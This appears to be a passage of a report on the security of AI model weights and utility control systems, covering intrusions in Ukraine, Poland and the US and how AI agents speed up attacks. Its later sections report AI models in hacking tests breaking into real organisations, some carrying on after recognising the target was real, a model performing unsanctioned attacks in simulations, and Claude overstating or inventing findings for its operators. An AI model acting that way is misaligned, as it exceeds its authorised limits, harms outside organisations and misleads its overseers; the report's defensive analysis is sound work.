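These controls protect only the copies to which the lab applies them, so an intruder can steal whichever copy is least protected. Labs use weights for training, research, internal work and public services, and sometimes let another organisation run a model on its own computers. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the openings for a thief, and attackers stole LastPass customers' vaults from a backup.

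### What labs have promised

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that some developers commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others had made no public commitments on security.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to model weights and a first version of limits on outgoing data, chiefly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

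*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to adopt security measures based on RAND's report "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities. The review gave the developer no credit for measurable security targets. Waiting spares a lab expense and inconvenience while its models are fairly harmless. But the lab can find such evidence only in a model it has already trained, so the dangerous weights would have only the old protection until the lab improved its security. A thief who copied them before then would still have them even after the upgrade.

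Protection against the most capable states is still largely a plan. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what AI security most needs. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is working on it, ranked fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights ranked eighth. RAND had already included confidential computing in SL4 two years earlier, but only "when available".

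A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems was first on the list. Gekker and colleagues argue that labs face threats from states that no company can meet alone. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they acknowledge that it could profit from several of the recommendations. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for more than 30 governments and international bodies, take a similar view of the difficulty. They think labs could make some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. They add that companies lack governments' classified intelligence about attackers.

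### Why no theft has come to light

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions in 2026, but OpenAI found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property, and Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its weights.

Weights have leaked without anyone having to get from an office computer to a guarded server. In two cases, they came from people who had permission to have them. Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with outside researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. RAND counts one of these cases, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

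The lack of known thefts may mean that the protections work. The best evidence is Anthropic's account of Cathedral, because the startup tried for days to get into Anthropic's own software and failed before it turned to other companies' products. At OpenAI, the malware apparently got no further than the code repositories. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* describes the 2026 incidents in which labs' own models broke into other organisations, but these incidents did not test a lab's defences against outsiders.

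But none of the three intruders is known to have tried to take weights. Cathedral was bound by a programme's rules, the TanStack malware collected credentials from whatever machines it infected, and OpenAI believed the forum intruder was a private individual. Even if all three had tried and failed, that would be weak evidence, because an attack that works 63% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of failing three times in a row.

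More capable intruders may also have tried without anyone noticing, or their victims may have kept quiet. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year. Storm-0558's use of a Microsoft signing key was discovered because the State Department noticed the intruders reading its mail. A state that copied a lab's weights could run the model on its own computers, where the lab would have no such chance to notice.

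The lack of known thefts is therefore better evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't. Criminals often reveal themselves by demanding money or selling what they have taken, so if they had stolen weights, the theft would probably have become known. An intelligence service has good reason to keep such a theft secret. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

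## From the office network to utility control systems

A power company could in principle cut its control systems off from every other network, because customers don't need online access to its breakers as they do to an AI lab's models. An intruder on an office laptop would then have no route to the control systems. In practice, office staff need readings from the equipment, and engineers need to reach it from home when something fails at night.

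### What crosses the division

A utility's operators run equipment at distant sites from a control room, using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. The software shows them the state of each breaker or pump and sends commands to the sites, where small industrial computers called controllers carry them out. The control room and the controllers are on the operational technology (OT) network, while email, billing and personnel records are on the office network. A firewall between the two networks should block everything except a few agreed connections. Staff who need to cross from one to the other must often log in first to a jump host, an intermediate computer that the company can watch closely.

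CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* suggests using a data diode where data needs to flow in only one direction. The device's hardware cannot carry anything the other way.

If a utility uses the outage-planning company's software, its planner needs to know how much power each line carries. A data diode can send those readings to the office without letting any commands back to the control system. Other connections work in both directions, either out of necessity or for convenience.

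- Remote access. Engineers may use a VPN to work on the control network from an office desk or from home, sometimes without a second factor.
- Shared accounts. Some control computers accept accounts from the office directory, so an intruder with control of the directory can log in to them.
- Data servers. These collect readings for people in the office, and some can also pass commands back to the equipment.
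- Suppliers. Some that maintain equipment remotely use the same password at many customers' sites.

CISA advises utilities not to allow permanent supplier connections into the control network. Instead, operators should open each connection themselves, for a limited time, and hold suppliers and employees to the same rules.

### Reaching, interrupting and steering a control system

An intruder who crosses the division has not yet caused a blackout. There are three outcomes to keep apart.

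- The intruder reaches a control system, and so can log in to it or send it commands. The pumps keep running and perhaps nobody notices.
- The intruder interrupts the system, for example by erasing the operators' computers. The equipment may stop, or it may carry on without supervision.
- The intruder causes a chosen physical effect, such as cutting off one district at four in the afternoon or running a generator until it breaks.

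A cyberattack can break a machine. In 2007, the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator in a simulated cyberattack, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University. In that experiment, however, the researchers did not have to reach the generator through somebody else's network.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the body through which North American power companies share warnings, makes a similar distinction. In its two-stage model, breaking into a control system completes only the first stage and does not count as an attack on that system. In the second stage, the intruder develops, tests and uses a way of affecting the equipment.

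### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. These were the first power cuts publicly acknowledged as the result of a cyberattack. The US government attributes them to Russian state hackers. SANS and E-ISAC reconstruct the attack roughly as follows.

1. Office staff received emails with Microsoft Office documents attached. Those who opened a document and agreed to run its macros, small programs inside the file, installed malware called BlackEnergy 3.
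2. The intruders collected passwords on the office networks and went after the systems that check everyone's logins.
3. They used employees' logins to enter the control networks through VPNs, which do not seem to have required a second factor.
4. They explored the control networks. Each company managed its grid with different software, so they had to learn three systems.
5. On the day, they took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers through the operators' own screens.

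The intruders had been inside for more than six months by then, and the whole operation had taken about nine months. They opened the breakers manually rather than through the malware, which helped them get in and made recovery harder. They attacked all three companies within half an hour.

The intruders also worked hard to delay the repair. They erased computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had got their screens back. They had arranged for the backup power to fail on the premises of at least one company, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

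Even so, the companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Kyivoblenergo, the first to report the attack, reported a three-hour outage, and the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security puts the total at under ten hours. But two months later, all three companies were still running their grids under constraints.

SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The 225,000 customers who lost power equalled about 0.6% of a population of more than 40 million, but one customer is often a whole household, so the share of people affected was probably larger. The number of substations affected is also uncertain, because the public total for the three companies was 27, but Kyivoblenergo alone had reported losing 30.

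The attackers probably reached the breakers through the infected office computers, but this is not proven. The US investigators relied on interviews at six organisations and could not review the technical evidence themselves. All three power companies had reported BlackEnergy infections, but the investigators did not establish whether the malware had played a part. In March 2016, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an update from the US government's team for industrial systems, described the logins as legitimate credentials "obtained via unknown means". Eleven days later, SANS and E-ISAC were more confident of this link, though they worked largely from public sources. CISA adds that any malware that gave remote access would have worked as well as BlackEnergy. An intruder who came in through a hijacked office program could therefore have started with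 much the same access.

Customers of three of the six organisations lost power, which the investigators called an operational effect. The other three organisations had intruders but no such effects. The investigators picked organisations that had first-hand experience of the attack, so the 50% share doesn't show how often intrusions lead to operational effects. The deceptive documents were part of a campaign against many Ukrainian organisations, and nobody has published how many of these the intruders tried to penetrate further.

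Requiring a second login factor on the VPNs would have hindered the intruders. SANS and E-ISAC also suggest limiting each operator's workstation to one part of the grid, so that an intruder on the computer that controls the eastern breakers cannot open the western ones. The companies apparently did not monitor their control networks. If they had, somebody might have noticed the intruders during those six months.

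### Volt Typhoon's long stay

Volt Typhoon is a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. It has kept footholds in some victims' office networks for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 joint advisory by CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies. The victims are mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. The advisory reports no disruption by the group.

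The agencies have "high confidence" that the group is preparing to disrupt control systems in a future crisis or war. They infer this from its choice of victims and its behaviour, which does not look like ordinary spying. After stealing logins, the group mostly stays quiet, then returns months or years later to check that the logins still work. In one case, it probably copied the victim's directory of accounts from three servers over four years. China denies involvement.

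Volt Typhoon usually gets in through firewalls, VPN devices and routers that face the internet, not through employees' computers. It turns to office computers later. At one victim, the intruders went to a network administrator's workstation for the administrator's browsing history. About four months later, they opened the files where the browser kept saved passwords.

The advisory's most detailed case is a water utility where the intruders moved around the network for nine months. They reached a server that managed other machines and was next to the control systems. They looked through connection settings saved on that server, which potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies do not report that the intruders used this access. At another victim, the intruders moved into one control system and were in a position to enter a second.

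The group also takes engineering documents. It collected diagrams and documentation for SCADA systems, switchgear and relays (the devices that detect faults and trip breakers) from one file server.

One victim, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two small towns in Massachusetts, has spoken publicly about its intrusion. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* reports that the FBI phoned the assistant general manager on a Friday afternoon in November 2023 and that agents arrived the following Monday. The intruders had been in the utility's systems since February. They were after its operating procedures and data on the layout of its grid.

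The intruders had come in through a flaw in a firewall. The firewall's maker had fixed the flaw in December 2022, but the outside firm that ran the utility's computers had still not installed the fix in August 2023, the utility's general manager told Lyons, a reporter for The Register. The utility later dismissed the firm. The federal government installed its own sensors and asked the utility to leave the hole open for a while so that officials could watch the intruders.

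Published accounts disagree about how far the intruders got. Infosecurity Magazine's *Volt Typhoon Accessed US OT Network for Nearly a Year* places them in the control network, while ITPro's *300 days under the radar* describes access to the office side. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, a summary of a Dark Reading article, credits segmentation with keeping them out of the control systems. The security company Dragos, which worked on the case, writes only that they were active "close to the utility's OT". It also lists office and control traffic on the same network among the utility's earlier problems, so there may have been no clear boundary between the two. Dragos sells monitoring for control networks and published the case to promote it, but it had the best access to the evidence. The utility later changed its network.

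### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms in Poland, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and two plants that produce heat and electricity. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, compared the attacks to arson because the intruders asked for no ransom and only wanted to destroy. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers the wind and solar farms and the larger of the two plants.

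The farms connect to the grid through substations that usually have no staff. Engineers maintain them remotely through a firewall that accepts connections from the internet. At every affected site, the firewall required only a password, and companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had the manufacturer's default password. The intruders damaged the controllers, so the grid company could no longer supervise the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too. It calculates that the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

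The larger plant heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its internal network since at least the spring, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the spring and December intruders were the same. They too came in through remote access accounts without a second factor. They were particularly interested in machines with "scada" in their names and gained administrator rights across the network. On the day of the December attack, intruders sent out a program that destroys files. The plant's security software detected changes to its decoy files and stopped the program on more than 100 machines. A second attempt failed the same day, and customers did not lose heat.

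The intruders got further at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 after an investigation of more than three months, traces their route to one of the wind farms.

The local grid company used a private mobile network to communicate with equipment at many sites, and the network's settings also let the sites connect to each other. From the wind farm, the intruders searched this network and found a controller at the heating plant that had a default password and a connection to the plant's control network. They explored the control network for a week. On 29 December they stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and for the plant's water treatment system.

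The plant's staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. They started the repair at about 7:30 in the morning, and the intruders remained in the network for more than two and a half hours after that. Contractors were working at the plant at the time, and the staff at first blamed the stoppage on a mistake by one of the contractors' engineers. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks. Similar interruptions elsewhere may have been recorded as ordinary faults.

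In this reconstruction, the intruders never used the plant's office network, so separating it from the control systems would not have kept them out. CERT Polska recommends treating a private mobile network that the plant does not control as no more trustworthy than the internet. Its surveys found the same settings at many other Polish organisations.

CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group that others associate with the FSB, Russia's security service. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that some firms instead suspect Sandworm, another Russian group. SecurityWeek reports that Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country.

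### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

A utility may also stop its own equipment because it has found an intruder on its office network. Colonial Pipeline carries a large part of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 its staff found a ransom demand on the office network, and the company shut down the whole pipeline. It began restarting the pipeline five days later, after drivers had emptied many filling stations in the south-east.

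Joseph Blount, then the company's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company had stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the control systems. There was no sign that the criminals had reached those systems. The criminals had got in through an old VPN account that needed only a password. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

These criminals did not have to learn three kinds of grid software, and they interrupted the service for much longer than the intruders in Ukraine did. But it was Colonial that decided to stop the pipeline, and a company more confident that its office network was separated from its control systems might have kept it running. An intruder who wants a shutdown therefore cannot count on the victim reacting as Colonial did. Littleton, for example, kept supplying power and water while Volt Typhoon was in its network.

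| | Way in | Furthest known point | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Probably office computers | Operators' screens | About 225,000 lost power for hours |
| Littleton, 2023 | Unpatched firewall | Close to the control systems, or inside them | None |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Firewalls at the sites | Controllers | None |
| Larger Polish heating plant, 2025 | Remote access accounts | Administrator rights on the internal network | None |
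| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | A wind farm and a mobile network | Controllers | None, though a turbine stopped |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Old VPN account | Office network | Fuel shortages after the company's own shutdown |

Ukraine is the only one of these cases in which intruders probably started on office computers and went on to cause an effect they had chosen. Office footholds could still be useful elsewhere. At Littleton and the larger Polish plant, the intruders used a firewall or remote access account to get into the internal network and did most of their work there. Someone who already controlled an employee's laptop could have skipped the first step, although an unstaffed wind farm may have no such laptop.

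### Knowing the plant

Industrial security specialists object that breaking in is the easier part. An intruder who is good at stealing passwords does not necessarily know which breaker supplies a hospital, or what the automatic protection will do when that breaker opens. SANS and E-ISAC consider the intruders' long study of the three Ukrainian companies their greatest strength, ahead of their tools and technical skill. They are also highly confident that the intruders tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

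How much an intruder has to know depends on the aim. The intruders at the Polish wind farms could ruin controllers with little understanding of the grid, but the farms kept generating. At the smaller heating plant, a week's study was enough for the intruders to stop a turbine. They failed to reach several motor drives there because they tried a connection the drives did not use. CERT Polska concludes that they most likely made this mistake because their study was incomplete. Damaging equipment is also harder than switching it off, because the intruder has to defeat whatever protects the equipment from being run dangerously.

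An intruder can obtain some of this knowledge from office systems. Volt Typhoon took diagrams of relays and switchgear from a file server, and it also wanted Littleton's operating procedures. CERT Polska reports that the intruders in the Polish campaign used stolen passwords to open cloud accounts, where they looked for email and files about SCADA systems and the modernisation of control networks. Some facts are public. Before the Ukrainian attack, equipment suppliers had posted lists of the device types and versions that the power companies used.

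Attackers who stay in a network longer can learn more about it. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* summarises Dragos' annual report for 2026, which found several state-linked groups working out how particular industrial processes behave. They look for engineers' workstations and copy configuration and alarm files, which are more useful than old diagrams because they describe how the equipment is set up now. CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026) reports that the group Dragos links to Volt Typhoon manipulated engineering workstations in the US. According to daily.dev, the group wanted to find out what would make a process shut down.

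Some groups also divide the work. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes one that breaks in and then hands its access to the Volt Typhoon-linked group, which moves towards the control systems. The group that breaks in therefore doesn't need to understand the plant.

Intruders may have plenty of time for this study, because Dragos estimates that fewer than one in ten control networks have the monitoring to detect it. Dragos sells such monitoring and so has an interest in the estimate, but the cases are consistent with it. Littleton learned of its intruders from the FBI, and the smaller Polish plant did not recognise the attack even after its turbine had stopped.

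An intruder still can't learn everything from documents. A diagram may be years old, and an alarm file doesn't show how quickly a control room will react or whether a crew can reach the substation in twenty minutes. The intruders in Ukraine had studied their victims for months, but power was restored the same day or soon after.

### An AI model at a Mexican water utility

A case from January 2026 is relevant to how an intruder learns which of a utility's many computers lead to its equipment, the first piece of that knowledge. An unknown intruder used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, to help break into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One victim was a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the campaign that the security company Gambit Security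 had recovered. Most were programs that the AI had written.

The intruder first compromised the utility's office network and then had Claude explore it. Claude came across a server that gave office staff data from the control systems and let them monitor and control equipment. Although nobody had asked it to look for control systems, Claude recognised the server's purpose and judged it a valuable target within hours of gaining access to the office network.

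The server had a login page that asked for a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, put together lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had got into the control systems.

Dragos concludes that the intruder had no meaningful knowledge of operational technology and that the AI provided that knowledge. The company adds that far more intruders know how to break into offices than know anything about control systems. If a model can show them which server to target, more of them may try to move from office networks into control systems.

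This knowledge was fairly modest, however. Claude could tell that a server was a route towards pumps and valves. The files do not show that it knew how this utility's pumps worked together or what would happen if somebody stopped one, and it never got far enough to need that knowledge. Dragos writes that current models make control systems easier to find but add no new ability to attack them. Dragos bases that judgement on the intrusions it has investigated, and in this one a password stopped the intruder before any such ability could matter.

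## How AI changes the work of turning footholds into access

The intruder at the Mexican water utility knew little about control systems, and an AI model supplied some of that knowledge within hours. Most victims of mass break-ins have been protected because intruders have not had enough skilled people to follow up on every break-in. If models can also do the rest of the work, they may remove that protection.

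Suppose a follow-on intrusion takes one skilled person two weeks. An intruder with 10,000 footholds would then need about 400 years of one person's work to try them all. The SolarWinds intruders, who pursued only about 100 of up to 18,000 customers, may have faced a limit of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, names two historic limits on cyber operations, the supply of skilled operators and the supply of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). An intruder who already has footholds can do without many of the exploits, so the shortage of skilled operators should matter more.

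Labour is probably not the only limit on how many footholds become access. The SolarWinds intruders also wanted to stay hidden, and many of the customers must have had nothing they were looking for. Cheaper labour wouldn't make those customers more interesting to a spy, but it could make them interesting to a criminal, because a small ransom is worth pursuing if the work costs almost nothing. Anthropic expects lower costs to make previously marginal targets worth attacking.

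### Four kinds of work

An intruder with many footholds must sort the victims, read what the footholds yield, find a path to something more valuable, and stay unnoticed throughout.

The evidence on sorting is mixed. One group in Anthropic's 2026 report collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another operation that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and recorded more than 900 successful exploits. At the water utility, Claude identified the important server without being asked. But Anthropic found that people still usually chose which organisations to attack and reviewed the results. Some sorting can also be done without AI, as when one criminal used an ordinary scanning program to search 1.8 million Android apps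 for forgotten keys.

Attackers are using AI to do more of the reading of victims' files. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code in intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026, including an Australian energy utility. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that it links to Midnight Blizzard, which broke into Microsoft's email. The group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, including whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts.

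Finding a path from a foothold to wider access is the work that most resembles a specialist's. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, set models a similar problem for defensive purposes. At a cost of less than £150, one model found a five-step route that let an ordinary user of a cloud platform reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

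The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malicious programs. When a product detected one, the agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to detect a tool, because intruders had to write a new one. Anthropic thinks a capable intruder could now, in theory, replace tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. But rebuilding a program doesn't hide what it does, so the unusual mailbox access that exposed the intruders at Microsoft would look the same with a new tool.

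### The campaign against about 30 organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of an intrusion campaign run largely by AI. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it considers a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

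Human operators chose the targets, and the group's software divided the work into small tasks for many copies of Claude. The copies explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials, moved to other machines and sorted the data they found. The operators approved the move from exploring to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

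In one example from the account, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one operator could in principle supervise about 20 intrusions at once. If people did 10 to 20% of all the work, as Anthropic estimates, the number would be nearer five to ten.

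Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so its operators had to check its results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Reader comments on *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025), a blog post about Anthropic's account, relay complaints that the account was marketing and lacked technical traces that other organisations could have looked for in their own networks. One reader replied that the group had mostly used standard, freely available tools, which leave few distinctive traces. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use AI too. Outsiders also can't check the 80 to 90% figure without evidence from the victims.

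Later cases make the general picture more believable, although Anthropic reported many of them too. Anthropic (2025) had already described a lone criminal who, using Claude Code, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The company later reported that in spring 2026 a French-speaking activist went after 42 targets, including political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of them. None of the 2026 intrusions used Anthropic's strongest models.

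The 2025 group and the activist had to get in from outside, which an intruder with footholds has already done, so these success rates don't measure how often footholds turn into access. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they probably overstate how well AI-run attacks usually go.

### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In a case Google described in September 2026, criminals ran AI agents from a breached cloud and took thousands of credentials from other organisations in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE reports that the parts of their system were simple: a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the breached cloud's addresses.

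The total counts credentials, not systems entered with them, so it helps show how fast an intruder can gather access but gives little indication of what that access was worth. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, predicts in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that criminals will prefer attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

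Defenders usually respond slowly. The security teams at LastPass and CircleCI learned of thefts from their companies a week or more afterwards, so a six-hour attack would have ended long before they responded.

### The agent that failed at Perplexity

An attack on Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, shows an agent working against better defences. In late October and early November 2026, an attacker used an AI agent to look for cloud credentials there, according to *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026). The attacker wanted to run frontier models from other developers at somebody else's expense, as in the LLMjacking cases.

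The attacker first created a few accounts and explored quietly. On 2 November the agent switched to mass attempts and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It guessed at the names of more than 3,300 files that might hold secrets, but opened none. Perplexity reports that its controls blocked every attempt to reach internal services, credentials or other users' data.

The attacker had left a server open to the public, and the files on it show how the agent organised its work. In one campaign, a single worker agent gave itself 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once. Perplexity counted 37 times when the agent marked a line of attack as a dead end, and the agent later used 19 of these as starting points for new attempts. A human team might also return to failed ideas, but it would have to pay someone for the time.

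This persistence also helped the agent at another company, where it found a customer's login token that somebody had deleted from the code but not from the record of earlier versions. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take administrative control of that customer's workspace. It also obtained secrets from a third company. The agent's success evidently depended a good deal on whether the victim had made an ordinary mistake.

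The attack was also conspicuous, even though the attacker spread the requests over more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses so that no single account would show its full scale. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that Perplexity's own AI agent product first raised the alarm, on the day the mass attempts began. An agent can work quietly if its operator tells it to, but this slows it down somewhat.

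### Tests on simulated networks

Public reports of attacks rarely give the number of failures. AISI avoids this problem by building simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and counting how often a model completes an attack on them.

| Range | What it simulates | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
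| Zero Energy | An attack on a better-defended company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The first two results date from earlier in 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the number of steps. The third comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones for the model to find but none in Zero Energy, so the two OpenAI models had to find unintended routes. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

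GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it would probably succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. A model with a lower success rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, trying 10,000 footholds would cost $500,000. The 400 years of skilled work in the earlier example would cost more than $40 million at $100,000 a year. The typical run presumably costs more than the fastest one, but even at ten times the price, the AI would be much cheaper. If attacks on real companies went like this run, labour would no longer limit attackers much.

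Real companies differ from the ranges in several ways. Nobody was watching Zero Energy for intruders, whereas a real security team might have shut the model out in the second hour. Thesis9 also reports that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The two earlier ranges had no active defences, and AISI describes their networks as small.

AISI also started the models inside the network in the two earlier ranges. Those ranges are therefore a fairly good test of what AI can do for an intruder who already has a foothold, but a poor test of whether it can break into a company from the internet.

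The Astra models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a criminal could do with the public versions.

The industrial result is the most uncertain. Only three of ten runs succeeded, and Cooling Tower is a single simulated control system. It has no operators who could reset the equipment, which staff did at the smaller Polish heating plant. Newer models may well do better on Cooling Tower, but each real plant works differently.

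### Break-ins that no human attacker ordered

In all the real intrusions so far, a person wanted the break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a test of their hacking ability, its models had gathered credentials and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500. In nearly all the runs the model presumably never tried to attack a real organisation, so this rate is not the chance that an attempted break-in succeeds.

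Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. It told them that everything was simulated and they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Anthropic says the models mostly thought the real systems were part of the exercise, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goals. It considers the incidents closer to a failure in running the tests than to an alignment failure.

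That explanation fits some runs better than others. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was not. A newer research model stopped when it realised the target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. Anthropic planned to have METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, review the incidents.

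These break-ins did not require skilled labour, because the models used basic methods such as trying weak passwords. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing before it told them on 27 July. Even conspicuous activity by an agent can therefore go undetected if nobody is monitoring for it.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in fully simulated exercises and found that it carried out attacks outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

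These incidents all began in test environments, not on office computers, with models that had instructions to break into something. They are evidence that a model can find credentials and use them against real organisations without human help, but they don't show how it would get from a salesperson's laptop to a guarded server. They are also weak evidence about what a misaligned AI would choose to do, because the models were carrying out an assignment, though they judged its limits badly.

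### Whether attacks have become more common

If a shortage of skilled people has been holding intruders back, cheap AI labour should lead to more attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it has begun to see this, with a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap models or illegally resold access to better ones.

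Three weeks earlier, by contrast, software makers were finding and fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a similarly increased rate, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both reports may be right, because they measure different things. Some of the AI-assisted attacks could also come from criminals who would otherwise have attacked by hand.

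The NCSC adds that the attackers are not exploiting any new kind of weakness, and that their tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. This supports the idea that AI mainly saves labour. An organisation with sound basic defences has therefore lost less protection than one that relied on attackers overlooking it.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders are short of skilled people too. Hugging Face's security team used AI agents to detect and stop the OpenAI models, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze the data from the 2025 campaign. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws in software and another, CodeMender, to help fix them. The programmers who maintain Linux, an operating system used on many servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026.

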